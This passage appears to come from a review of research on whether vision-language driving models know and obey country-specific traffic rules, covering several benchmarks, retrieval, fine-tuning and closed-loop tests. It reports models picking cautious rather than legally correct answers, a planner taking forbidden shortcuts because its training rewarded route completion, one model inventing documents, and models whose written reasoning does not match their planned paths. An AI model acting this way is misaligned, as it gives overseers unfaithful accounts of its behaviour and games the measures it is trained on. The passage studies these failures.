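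Still, the paper's main conclusion is probably right for Japan. Adding the relevant rule to the prompt raised InternVL3-8B's score on Japanese perception questions from 17.6% to 95.8%, which would be hard to explain if the model couldn't see the signs.

The researchers didn't test prompts that name the country but leave out the rule. They wanted models to work out the location from the scene, but a real car can get its location from satellite navigation. If naming Japan corrected most of the answers, it would mean the models had already learned the rule, and developers could fix much of the problem by including the car's location in the prompt.

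### Answers without the picture

Ma, Xiao and Jiang also blurred or removed the pictures. The table shows accuracy when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Original picture | Blurred picture | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 61.01 | 58.94 | 48.53 |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.12 | 56.90 | 45.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.82 | 56.98 | 47.16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.15 | 43.06 | 40.53 |

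All four models scored at least 15 points above chance without the pictures, even though only the pictures showed which country a question was about. LLaVA-1.6-7B hardly used the pictures. The other three lost only 2 to 3 points when the pictures were blurred, so most of their correct answers didn't depend on fine detail such as the text on signs.

Ma, Xiao and Jiang attribute this to models defaulting to cautious actions, such as slowing down or yielding, which are often correct in planning and prediction questions. If so, models should do worse where the law permits more, for example in China, where turning right on red is usually legal. The evidence is mixed. InternVL3-8B got its lowest planning score in China, but Gemma3-12B got its highest there (88.4%).

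The filter's weakness could also contribute. If most of the six countries share an answer, a model can often be right by giving that answer, with or without a picture.

InternVL3-8B scored 65.5% when given the local rule but no picture, higher than with the picture and no rule. The rule apparently narrows the options so much that the model can answer many questions without the picture.

### Larger models and other countries

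The biggest gap in these results is that they include none of the strongest models. Ma, Xiao and Jiang left out commercial models because researchers can't inspect or retrain them in the same way. The models they tested are also small compared with some intended for driving, such as Alpamayo 2 Super.

Larger models seem to read signs better. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested models on descriptions of complex traffic signs. InternVL3-8B scored 54.07%, while the 78-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 68.02%. The difference in scores doesn't show how much more the larger model knows about national rules.

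DriveCombo gives some evidence about commercial models. Ma and colleagues state that its prompts name the country, so the models don't have to guess it. On questions with a single rule, the six commercial models averaged:

- 86.29% for the US
- 85.89% for China
- 83.55% for the UK
- 79.05% for Australia
- 73.86% for Japan

Japan comes last again in DriveCombo, although it trails the US by only 12 points, compared with 32 for InternVL3-8B in GeoDrive-Bench. Naming the country may help the models, and the commercial ones probably have more knowledge to draw on. But the two benchmarks use different questions, and DriveCombo's Japanese questions could be harder than its American ones.

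A high score on one country's licence test shows that a model knows that country's rules, but not that it would stop applying them in another country. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) includes a simulated Italian licence exam with 30 questions, of which a candidate may get three wrong. The language of such a test reveals the country, as it did in the Vietnamese test. Testing whether models switch rules would require giving current commercial models the same scene several times, each time with a different country named in the prompt.

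## Experiments that supply the missing rule

Giving a model the local rule should correct a wrong answer if the model didn't know the rule, but it won't help much if the model misread the scene or reasoned badly. Researchers have tried four remedies on driving questions, and the results help separate these causes.

### Four remedies

Step-by-step prompting gives the model no new information, so a figure such as New Jersey's hydrant distance still has to come from memory.

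Retrieval searches the handbook for passages to put in the prompt. A small embedding model turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, and the search selects the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's.

Researchers can also skip the search and put the exact rule in the prompt. This shows how well a model would do if the search always found the right rule, which a car on the road can't count on.

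Fine-tuning changes the model itself. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters over thousands of training questions to make the correct answers more likely. DriveQA and DriveCombo used LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### Gains on DriveQA and DriveCombo

Wei and colleagues added the remedies one after another, so each column below includes the remedies in the columns before it. Each figure is the five small models' mean percentage of correct answers on DriveQA's written questions, calculated from the published scores.

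| Question type | Unaided | With step-by-step prompting | Plus retrieval | Plus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and distance limits | 47.9 | 52.4 | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| Parking and wheel positioning | 42.4 | 42.4 | 55.6 | 75.3 |
| Right of way and lane selection | 51.4 | 58.5 | 69.7 | 88.3 |
| Reported average | 58.4 | 60.3 | 67.2 | 82.2 |

Accuracy improved least on questions about limits. The models got almost a third of these wrong, even with handbook passages in the prompt and training on similar questions. A few principles cover most right-of-way questions, so training on some of them probably helps with the rest, but training on one state's distances doesn't help with another's.

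With step-by-step prompting, three of the five models gained less than 2 points on limits. On parking, its gains and losses cancelled out exactly. Llama-3.2 dropped from 35.64% to 26.73%, or about nine fewer correct answers.

Ma and colleagues tested the remedies on DriveCombo, adding them one at a time in the same order. On level 5 questions, where two rules conflict, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.0% unaided, 36.8% with step-by-step prompting, 40.9% with five retrieved passages as well, and 60.2% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained.

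The training set for DriveCombo contained every individual rule and 80% of the questions, and the researchers tested the model on the other 20%. The test resembles a learner's exam, which has new questions about law the learner has studied, so it doesn't show that the model could handle a rule missing from its training.

Fine-tuning also raised scores on DriveQA's picture questions, but the gains were much smaller on real street photographs than in the CARLA simulator. LLaVA-1.6's average score across the four groups of simulated signs rose from 44% to 87%, while the same training raised its score on the photographs only from 53.18% to 57.71%. Mini-InternVL gained 36 points in the simulator and 11 on the photographs. None of the four fine-tuned models came close to the 84.73% that GPT-4o scored on the photographs without this training. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned a good deal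 about CARLA's graphics along with the signs.

### Why step-by-step prompting sometimes hurts

Step-by-step prompting raised the scores of all five tested models at every level of DriveCombo, by 1 to 3 points on average. It also raised the DriveQA average for four of five models, but it lowered the overall GeoDrive-Bench scores of five of seven models.

Differences between the models can't explain this, because the same two models gained points on DriveCombo and lost points on GeoDrive-Bench. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.5 and lost 8.3, and Gemma 3 12B gained 1.1 and lost 1.6.

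The prompts are a more likely reason. DriveCombo's questions name the country, and DriveQA's are all American. In GeoDrive-Bench, a model that replies with a single letter doesn't have to name a country, but the step-by-step prompt from Ma, Xiao and Jiang makes it name the country and its rule first, so a wrong guess can distort the rest of its reasoning.

The tests without pictures support this explanation. Without a picture, a model can only guess the country, and step-by-step prompting had a worse effect on all four tested models than it did with pictures. The prompt raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's score by 1 point with pictures and lowered it by 3.6 points without them. InternVL3-8B's loss, however, grew by less than a point.

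Another possible cause is the 512-token limit (a token is a word or part of a word), which may have cut off some answers before the final letter. But the models did much better under the same limit when the prompt supplied the rule, even though that prompt also asked for four written steps.

### Supplying the exact rule

Supplying the exact rule raised the overall GeoDrive-Bench scores of all seven models by 12 to 19 points. On Japanese perception questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 16.4% to 82.4%.

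The size of the gain partly reflects how the researchers made the test. They generated the questions from the same handbooks that supply the rules, so a rule can come close to stating the answer. LLaVA-1.6-7B's improvement came entirely from reading the text, since it scored 57.1% with the rule and the picture and 57.3% with the rule alone.

Giving a model the correct rule can also make its answers worse. Four of the seven models did worse on Indian planning questions when given the rule, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 76.2% to 53.6%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

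### Searching Romanian traffic law

Two Romanian studies tested retrieval with real exam questions. Each question has three options, more than one of which can be correct, and a model has to choose every correct option and no others. Candidates need 22 correct answers out of 26, about 85%, to pass.

*RoD-TAL* (Man, Smădu and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,156 questions from a Romanian learner site and 443 articles of law, and links most of the questions to the relevant articles. On 128 text questions held back for testing, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 63.3% without the law and 91.4% with ten retrieved articles. On text questions with no linked article, retrieval barely changed o4-mini's score, from 82.3% to 83.4%. These questions may depend more on general driving knowledge.

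The gain also depended on training the search model. Given only the wording of the question, a standard embedding model found 49% of the relevant articles in its top ten results, and adding the answer options raised this to 59%. After Man and colleagues trained the model on questions paired with the correct articles and with similar-looking wrong ones, it found 88% of the relevant articles for questions outside its training set.

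For GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, the wording of the prompt mattered as much as access to the law. The model scored 43.0% without retrieval, 55.5% with retrieval and 63.3% when given exactly the right articles. With retrieval and a revised prompt, which included an instruction to follow the law when an answer seems "safer" but contradicts it, the score rose to 75.0%. The researchers wrote this prompt after studying the models' errors, which included choosing the cautious option over the legally correct one, so some of the gain may be specific to this exam.

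Removing step-by-step reasoning while keeping the revised prompt and the retrieved articles lowered GPT-4o mini's score to 47.7%. Mistral Small 3.1, an open model, scored 53.9% with or without step-by-step reasoning. The effect of step-by-step prompting also varies widely between models, even with the same questions and law.

Supplying the law helped much less on questions with pictures. On 316 such questions, o4-mini scored 71.5% unaided, 75.6% with retrieved laws and sign descriptions, and 77.8% when given exactly the right ones. The highest score was still below the pass mark, and since the model already had the right laws and sign descriptions, most of its remaining errors must come from misreading the picture or misapplying the law.

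*CarDrivingTutor* (Buracu, Neagu and Dascalu, 2025) found a similar difference between text and picture questions. For the picture questions, a separate program identified the traffic signs and added their official definitions to the prompt.

| Model | Text questions right, of 827: unaided | With retrieval | Picture questions right, of 385: unaided | With retrieval and sign definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
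| Gemma 3 27B | 426 | 532 | 177 | 196 |
| LLaVA 34B | 380 | 423 | 181 | 180 |

Gemma's best result, 64% on text questions, is far below a passing score. The retrieved passages came partly from an online course for learners, which may explain exam questions more directly than the law does, so retrieving statutes alone could help less.

### When the lookup goes wrong

A car that looks up the law while driving will sometimes get the wrong passage, too many passages or none. Ma, Xiao and Jiang tested the first two cases on GeoDrive-Bench. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published scores for each question type.

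| What the prompt contains | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, answer with a letter | 58.8 | 61.0 | 60.1 |
| No rule, step-by-step prompting | 50.5 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| The exact rule | 77.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| A wrong rule | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| A whole handbook | 61 | 77 | 73 |

Ma, Xiao and Jiang emphasise the drop in scores when a wrong rule replaces the right one, which is 15 to 20 points for these models. But the models score only 1 to 4 points lower with a wrong rule than with no rule, so most of the drop comes from losing the help of the right rule.

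This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the experiment took the wrong rule from another section of the same country's handbook. A question about a stop sign might come with a rule about bus lanes, which is irrelevant but doesn't contradict the right answer. The experiment didn't test the more serious case, where the retrieved rule fits the scene but gives the wrong instruction. This could happen when a car crosses a border and keeps using the previous country's rule on red lights.

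The paper's figures show that a whole handbook noticeably harms only one of the untrained models, Qwen3-VL-8B, although the paper reports this harm for the untrained models in general. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 83.3% to 51.5% on planning questions and from 78.6% to 49.5% on predicting what others will do. The other two did about as well with the handbook as with the exact rule. However, the handbooks have only 20 short sections, and a country's full traffic law is much longer.

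*RoD-TAL* accidentally tests what happens when a lookup returns nothing. For questions with no attached article, one version of the prompt introduced a list of relevant documents but left the list empty. Mistral invented documents instead of answering the question, and it scored 4.4%, compared with 68.0% when the introduction was removed. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 coped with the same prompt. A lost data connection could leave a similar empty list in a car's prompt, so developers need to test for it.

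Even when a search succeeds, a model may not rely on the articles it receives. Man and colleagues found that models citing more articles were more likely to cite ones that the search had not supplied. Of the models they compared, o4-mini cited such articles most often, although it also answered the most questions correctly.

Satellite navigation can easily identify which country a car is in, but finding the right rule is harder because a street doesn't provide useful search terms the way an exam question does. On the Romanian picture questions, a search based on the question and options found 60% of the relevant laws, rising to 77% when o4-mini also rewrote the query after looking at the picture. A car would have to write the whole query from what its cameras show, and it might have to do so every few seconds.

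Jian and colleagues derive driving requirements from Chinese traffic law. If engineers do this in advance, lawyers can check each requirement before any car uses it. The car must still match the requirement to the scene. Their work-zone example, in which a search returned the general speed limits, shows how that can fail. Someone must also update the requirements whenever the law changes.

### Training a model to answer without the rule

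A developer could avoid the lookup by training the model to remember the rules. Ma, Xiao and Jiang tried this with a method called DriveOPD, which starts with two copies of the same model. The "teacher" receives the picture, the question and the country's handbook, with the country's name removed. The "student" receives only the picture and the question.

The student writes an answer, one token at a time. At each token, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

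*L* = (1/*T*) Σ KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at token *t*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows the more they differ. The teacher never changes. If the method works, the student learns to answer without the handbook the way the teacher does with it.

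After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, and InternVL3-8B's rose from 61.0% to 77.3%. Without being given a rule, both scored slightly higher than their untrained versions did when given the exact rule. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Japanese perception questions rose from 16.4% to 97.2%.

However, Ma, Xiao and Jiang trained the models on all 5,053 questions in the benchmark and then tested them on the same questions. They argue that this is "not label leakage in the usual sense", because the training never used the answer key. But the teacher model had the handbook the questions were based on and could answer most of them correctly, so the student model was trained to give mostly correct answers to the test questions.

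The scores can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new questions. Each question appeared only once in training, which limits memorisation, and the models may have learned some general facts. For example, learning a few signs could correct hundreds of answers to the Japanese perception questions. But on the Japanese region questions, which cover a wider range of national conventions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only from 26.7% to 28.1%. A proper test would keep some questions, and preferably some rules, out of the training data.

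A memorised rule is also hard to replace. When the researchers gave the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B the correct rule, its score fell from 75.7% to 71.6%. They present the trained models' resistance to wrong rules as an advantage, because looking up the wrong rule does less harm. But if a country changes its law on turning at red lights, the same resistance could make a model keep following the old law after its handbook is updated.

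### Does learning the rules improve path planning?

DriveQA and DriveCombo both claim that training on traffic rules also makes a model better at planning a path. The evidence comes mainly from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in the US and Singapore. The open-loop test on these drives measures the planned path's error in metres after 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

Ma and colleagues report that training on DriveCombo reduced this error by 17.3%. That figure follows from their printed averages, but two of these averages are wrong. For LLaVA-1.6 after DriveCombo training, the three errors are 1.27, 3.29 and 3.92 metres, which average 2.83, but the printed average is 2.68. The table below shows every average recalculated from the three printed errors.

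| Model | Training | Printed average | Recalculated average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | None | 3.24 | 3.25 | |
| LLaVA-1.6 | DriveQA | 2.91 | 2.91 | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | DriveCombo | 2.68 | 2.83 | 12.9% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | None | 3.06 | 3.06 | |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | DriveQA | 2.71 | 2.70 | 11.6% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | DriveCombo | 2.53 | 2.62 | 14.2% |

The corrected reductions are 12.9% and 14.2%, assuming the averages are wrong and the individual error values are right. DriveCombo's advantage over DriveQA also shrinks to about 3% for both models.

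The two papers also report different errors for LLaVA-1.6 before training. Wei and colleagues give 2.98 metres, not 3.24, although the papers' other shared results are identical. The baselines may come from different set-ups, because Wei and colleagues label theirs as OpenEMMA, an open-source system that uses multimodal models to plan paths. Measured from 2.98 metres, DriveCombo training reduces the error by only about 5%, and DriveQA training by about 2%. InternVL-2.5-8B has no such discrepancy, so its 14.2% is the better evidence of an improvement.

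That improvement still may not come from learning the rules, because fine-tuning also gives a model practice with road scenes and driving vocabulary. To separate these effects, researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same pictures with questions about colours or vehicle types. If its planning improved just as much, learning the rules would not explain the improvement.

Results on BDD-OIA are mixed. In this test, a model looks at a real street scene, chooses which actions are possible, such as moving forward or stopping, and gives reasons. Wei and colleagues scored InternVL-2.5-8B with F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen actions and has a maximum of 1.

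| Training | Overall F1 for actions | Mean F1 across actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.295 |
| DriveQA only | 0.410 | 0.223 |
| BDD-OIA only | 0.707 | 0.491 |
| DriveQA and BDD-OIA | 0.733 | 0.529 |

Training on DriveQA alone made the model worse at choosing actions, but it helped slightly when the model also trained on BDD-OIA itself. Practice on multiple-choice questions may have disrupted how the model answers other kinds of question, and the BDD-OIA training may have repaired this. Whatever the cause, the result contradicts the simple claim that a model that learns the rules will choose better actions.

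Even a large, reliable reduction in nuScenes error wouldn't show that a model drives more legally. Suppose a recorded driver stops 1 metre before the line at a red light. One planned path stops 4 metres before the line, and another stops 1 metre beyond it, on the crosswalk. The legal path has an error of 3 metres and the illegal one an error of 2, so the illegal path scores better.

The choice of recordings makes this worse. Wei and colleagues describe nuScenes as "generally uneventful", with few signs. On an ordinary stretch of road, a model can match the human driver by staying in its lane at a steady speed, regardless of what it knows about the law. Researchers would have to let the fine-tuned models drive to find out whether the training changes their behaviour at a stop sign or a red light. Ma and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in DriveCombo's scenes, but with two other planners that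 had not had this training.

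## Rule-following in simulated traffic

Closed-loop tests measure what a car does at a stop sign. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision and Language* that question sets typically don't check whether a correct description of a scene leads the car to brake or yield.

Most closed-loop tests, however, don't give results for separate rules. Their main figure is usually a driving score. Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, use the official formula of the CARLA simulator's public ranking:

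driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. A car that finishes the route but drops to an infraction score of 0.7 by running red lights gets a driving score of 70, the same as a car that breaks no rule but gets stuck after 70% of the route. Hu and colleagues list a driving score of 78.84 for AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, on a CARLA test called Bench2Drive, but that number doesn't show whether AutoVLA stops at red lights.

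The current CARLA ranking also reports infraction counts, according to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These counts are more informative, but they depend on which situations a route contains, so a route without roundabouts doesn't test whether a car yields at them.

### How TrafficSignBench works

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) designed a closed-loop test that gives a result for each rule. They added the rules behind 34 traffic signs to MetaDrive, an open simulator, and wrote an automatic checker for each sign that records violations as the car drives. They chose signs from the Russian traffic code that require or forbid something, rather than only warn or inform, and that appear in Moscow's database of street signs. By their count, 97% of the signs have an equivalent in the UK and 91% in China.

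Some of the signs have the same effect or only end an earlier restriction, so the 34 signs produce 29 types of scenario in four groups:

- **Priority** (6 types): yielding at junctions without lights, at roundabouts and at crosswalks.
- **Speed** (4 types): maximum limits, minimum limits and speed zones.
- **Obstacles** (8 types): getting around a blockage and staying out of bus and bicycle lanes.
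- **Routing** (11 types): no-entry signs, forbidden turns, mandatory directions and one-way streets.

In ordinary traffic, a planner can easily obey a sign by accident. A car doesn't have to yield if no other car is coming, and a 60 km/h limit has no effect on a car doing 40. The researchers therefore built scenes in which the car has to change its behaviour to comply. In the yielding scenes, the simulator releases a line of cars on the main road just as the test car arrives. In the routing scenes, two routes lead to the destination, and a no-entry sign prohibits the shorter, faster one.

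The road layouts come from real maps of Moscow. Each scenario type has 100 maps with 10 variants each, which makes 29,000 scenes in total. Of these, 5,800 are reserved for testing and use maps that don't appear in the training scenes.

The main measure is the percentage of scenes in which the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. If only obedience counted, a car would also succeed by stopping in front of a no-entry sign and staying there, or by crashing before the forbidden turn. Smirnova and colleagues average the results over the 29 scenario types, so every type counts equally.

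### Scores by group of signs

Eight of the 17 tested planners are standard ones. Five of these are versions of IDM, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. Of the other three, PPO and CaRL learned by trial and error in simulation, and PlanT-2 learned by imitating expert drives. Another eight planners add hand-written constraints to the standard ones, such as braking hard before a stop line. The last is a fine-tuned version of PlanT-2.

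The first five columns of figures give the main measure, in percent.

| Planner | All types | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Driving score | Reached destination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, default version | 7.2 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 66.4 |
| IDM, variant 1 | 9.0 | 17.4 | 34.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 27.6 | 51.8 |
| PPO | 3.2 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 67.9 |
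| CaRL | 2.9 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 39.6 | 73.7 |
| PlanT-2 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 28.6 | 56.1 |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 72.3 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| CaRL with added constraints | 80.0 | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The standard planners score between 2.9% and 9.0% on rule-following. CaRL has the best driving score among them, 39.6, but the worst rule-following result. Its training rewarded completing routes, which encouraged it to take the shorter way.

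CaRL reached its destination in 73.7% of the scenes but obeyed the sign in only about 4% of those successful trips. The fine-tuned PlanT-2 arrived about equally often but obeyed the sign in about 96% of its successful trips.

The standard planners had no explicit access to the rules, and PlanT-2 received proper inputs for the signs only when the researchers fine-tuned it. The low scores therefore mainly show how little a planner learns about signs when nobody designs or trains it to follow them.

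Hand-written constraints raised CaRL's score from 2.9% to 80.0% without changing the planner itself. That supports designs like Waymo's, in which a separate layer checks each proposed path against traffic law. But the constrained planners in this test had information about exactly which rule each scene involved, which a real car has to work out.

Smirnova and colleagues also checked whether the usual measures rank the planners in the same order as the rule score does. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation between driving score and rule score was −0.20, so driving score barely predicted compliance. Collision rate had the strongest correlation, at −0.93, meaning that planners with fewer collisions tended to follow the rules better. For routing signs, however, the correlation with collisions was only 0.07, since a car can drive into a forbidden street without hitting anything. These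 figures are based on nine planners, five of which are versions of the same formula.

### Does the planner use the signs?

To fine-tune PlanT-2, the researchers ran the eight constrained planners through the training scenes. They discarded drives that broke the rule or didn't reach the destination, then kept up to two of the fastest and smoothest for each scene. This left 36,828 drives. They trained PlanT-2 to imitate 29,462 of them and held back the rest for validation. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

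Smirnova and colleagues tested whether practice alone might explain this improvement, since a planner trained on thousands of scenes in which the shorter route is illegal could simply learn to take the longer one. They ran the fine-tuned planner on 580 of the test scenes with the identity of the signs removed, so that it received each sign only as an object of unknown type.

| Group | With sign identity (%) | Without sign identity (%) |
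|---|---|---|
| Priority | 55.5 | 12.6 |
| Speed | 96.3 | 17.5 |
| Obstacles | 83.8 | 5.6 |
| Routing | 65.6 | 23.4 |
| All 580 scenes | 72.8 | 15.4 |

The planner depends on being given the sign's identity, except at crosswalks, where it yielded in every scene with or without that information. The researchers attribute the exception to the road markings and visible pedestrians, which also indicate that the car has to yield.

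Compliance without the requirement to arrive is harder to interpret. It is 96.6% over the full test but 90.3% on the 580 scenes with sign identity, and chance can't explain that gap. The two figures probably use different criteria. The main measure, which also requires arrival, is about 72% in both cases.

In the full test, the fine-tuned planner broke the rule in 3.4% of scenes. In another 24.7%, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination. For example, it never disobeyed the sign that allows only going straight or turning right, but it completed 36.0% of those scenes and had a collision in 37.5%.

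Violations were concentrated where the car had to interact with other road users. Compliance at crosswalks and roundabouts was about 81%, and these two scenarios accounted for 36.4% of all violations. Right of way was also a weak point in Wei and colleagues' question test.

### What TrafficSignBench leaves out

The simulator supplies the signs as data, so the planners don't have to find signs in camera images or tell similar ones apart. Each scene tests a single rule, whereas DriveCombo's hardest questions combine several. The four groups don't include traffic lights, stopping or parking, so a planner could score 100% and still run red lights or park illegally.

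The planners also aren't multimodal models. The fine-tuned PlanT-2 has about 37 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Alpamayo 2 Super, and it outputs a path and a speed instead of words. The planners' results, including CaRL's 2.9%, therefore don't show how the models in the question tests, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, would behave at a no-entry sign.

### Adding messages about lights and signs

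Schmidt and colleagues tested planners built on language models, and their tests included traffic lights. Their system, TLS-Assist, uses a separate detector to find lights and signs in the camera images, then adds a message to the model's prompt, such as "Red light ahead, stop the vehicle!" They tried it with two existing systems, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in eight simulated CARLA towns.

| Driving score | No messages | Messages about lights | Messages about lights and signs |
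|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 40.38 | 46.08 | 42.57 |
| BEVDriver | 44.70 | 48.69 | 48.12 |

Schmidt and colleagues report that the messages consistently reduced violations at lights and signs. But BEVDriver's infraction score got slightly worse with both kinds of message, falling from 0.90 to 0.86. It also covered more of its routes, 57% compared with 50%, so it had more chances to collide with something or break another rule.

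The improvement doesn't show why the models ran lights before. The message includes both the light's colour and an instruction to stop, so it would help a model that hadn't detected the light and also one that had detected it but didn't stop.

TLS-Assist can also report the wrong colour at large junctions, because when it detects several lights, it reports the colour that most of them show. If two lights for straight-ahead traffic are green and the left-turn arrow is red, it would report green to a car turning left. Multimodal models had similar trouble matching lights to lanes in the picture tests.

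### Training with Highway Code rules

A planner can also learn from a program that checks its actions against the law. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this with parts of the UK Highway Code. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open multimodal model, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to copy the steering and throttle of an automated expert driver from about 20,000 CARLA images. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good actions:

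1. The model proposes four possible actions for an image.
2. A simple motion formula calculates where each action would take the car.
3. Another multimodal model, which the training doesn't change, turns the image into true-or-false facts, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross.
4. A logic program uses these facts to decide which rules apply. It gives each action +1 for a rule it satisfies and −1 for a rule it violates.
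5. The reward is the average of these scores plus a small bonus, minus a penalty for departing from the expert's action.

The program covers three parts of the Highway Code:

- **Rule 125, safe speed.** The program sets one speed each for the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility, and the car must not exceed the lowest of the four.
- **Rule 126, following distance.** The required gap is the normal stopping distance times the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and type of vehicle.
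- **Rule H, priority for vulnerable road users.** The car must start to slow down for people at crossings and for pedestrians crossing a road it is turning into.

The formulas are the researchers' interpretation of more general advice. The distance rule uses only the largest factor, so fog on an icy road may require no bigger gap than ice alone.

The table gives the average score for each rule across the test images where that rule applies, from −1 (always violated) to +1 (always satisfied). The last column shows the best of three versions of the reinforcement learning.

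| Rule | After copying the expert | After training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority for vulnerable road users | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The pass rate over all rules rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The model with the 92.9% rate had a serious fault. Its score of −1.00 means that it never began to slow down when it had to yield, but such situations were evidently too rare to affect the overall rate much.

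Dagda and colleagues note that the expert's driving didn't always comply with the rules, so the model probably copied some of its faults from the expert. On icy roads, the model kept to a safe speed in only 43.6% of cases after the first stage and in all cases after the second.

The perfect yielding score seems to depend on the whole set of rules. Removing the yielding rule from the reward raised yielding violations from 0% to 6.1%, but removing only the speed rule also raised them to 5.4%, and removing only the distance rule raised them to 4.4%. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers.

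A bigger problem is that the same logic program rewarded the model in training and graded it in the test. If the model that describes the images misses a pedestrian, the yielding rule doesn't apply and the program records no violation. Slowing down also makes it easier to comply with all three rules, and the model gets no reward for making progress. The best version braked in 38.7% of cases where it was driving straight, compared with about 30% for the other two. TrafficSignBench guards against excessive caution by requiring the car to reach its destination.

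The test was also offline, so the model chose actions for about 3,600 recorded images from CARLA but never drove the car. Unlike the open-loop path errors reported for DriveQA and DriveCombo, the result measures rule compliance, but it can't show how a late reaction would affect the situations that follow.

### Correct words, wrong path

No published study appears to have scored the same model on traffic-law questions and on the violations it commits while driving. The closest research compares what a model writes about a scene with the path it plans. That research covers hazards and manoeuvres rather than traffic law, but gives reason to doubt that a model that answers questions about a rule correctly will also follow it.

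Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested ten models on rare situations such as road closures, accidents and construction zones. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then planned a path. In 50% to 97% of the scenarios, depending on the model, at least one steering or acceleration action in the text didn't match the path. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths, but its text and path matched fully in only 14% of scenarios, compared with 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 33% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

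When text and path disagreed, the action in the text was usually better. Testing such a model with questions would therefore overstate how well it drives. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise reports that a move to the left or right in the text of two Alpamayo models gave almost no information about which way their paths went. AutoVLA's paths followed its text much more closely.

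The most detailed study of the cause is *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* by Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), who placed stationary obstacles in front of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo 1.5. A simple program could detect almost perfectly from the model's internal data whether an obstacle was there, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

The failure persisted in closed-loop simulation. In 24 scenes, the car ahead stopped and the test car had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed down a little but still hit the stopped car in 13 of them.

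Several experiments suggest that the model's plans depend too heavily on how fast the car has been going. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another experiment, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

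The model was able to brake, and it avoided the stopped vehicle in all 24 scenes when Cercola and colleagues supplied the obstacle's exact position and steered the path generator away from it, without retraining the model. The fault therefore lies in the connection between what the model detects and the path it generates, so teaching it more about obstacles would not address the problem. A model with the same fault could correctly explain why a car must stop at a red light and then drive through it, though nobody has tested this.

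General-purpose chatbots have the more basic problem of controlling a car at all. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four of them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a safety driver ready to brake. The models received camera images and set the steering and speed, up to 3.5 metres per second. The car could keep moving while they worked out the next command. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat.

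| Model | Best progress along the course |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, in about five minutes. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a sixteen-year-old would need well under a minute. The other models misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on, or acted on outdated images. Between attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 correctly described what they had done wrong, but then drove much as before. The project's website lists 6% for all three of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts.

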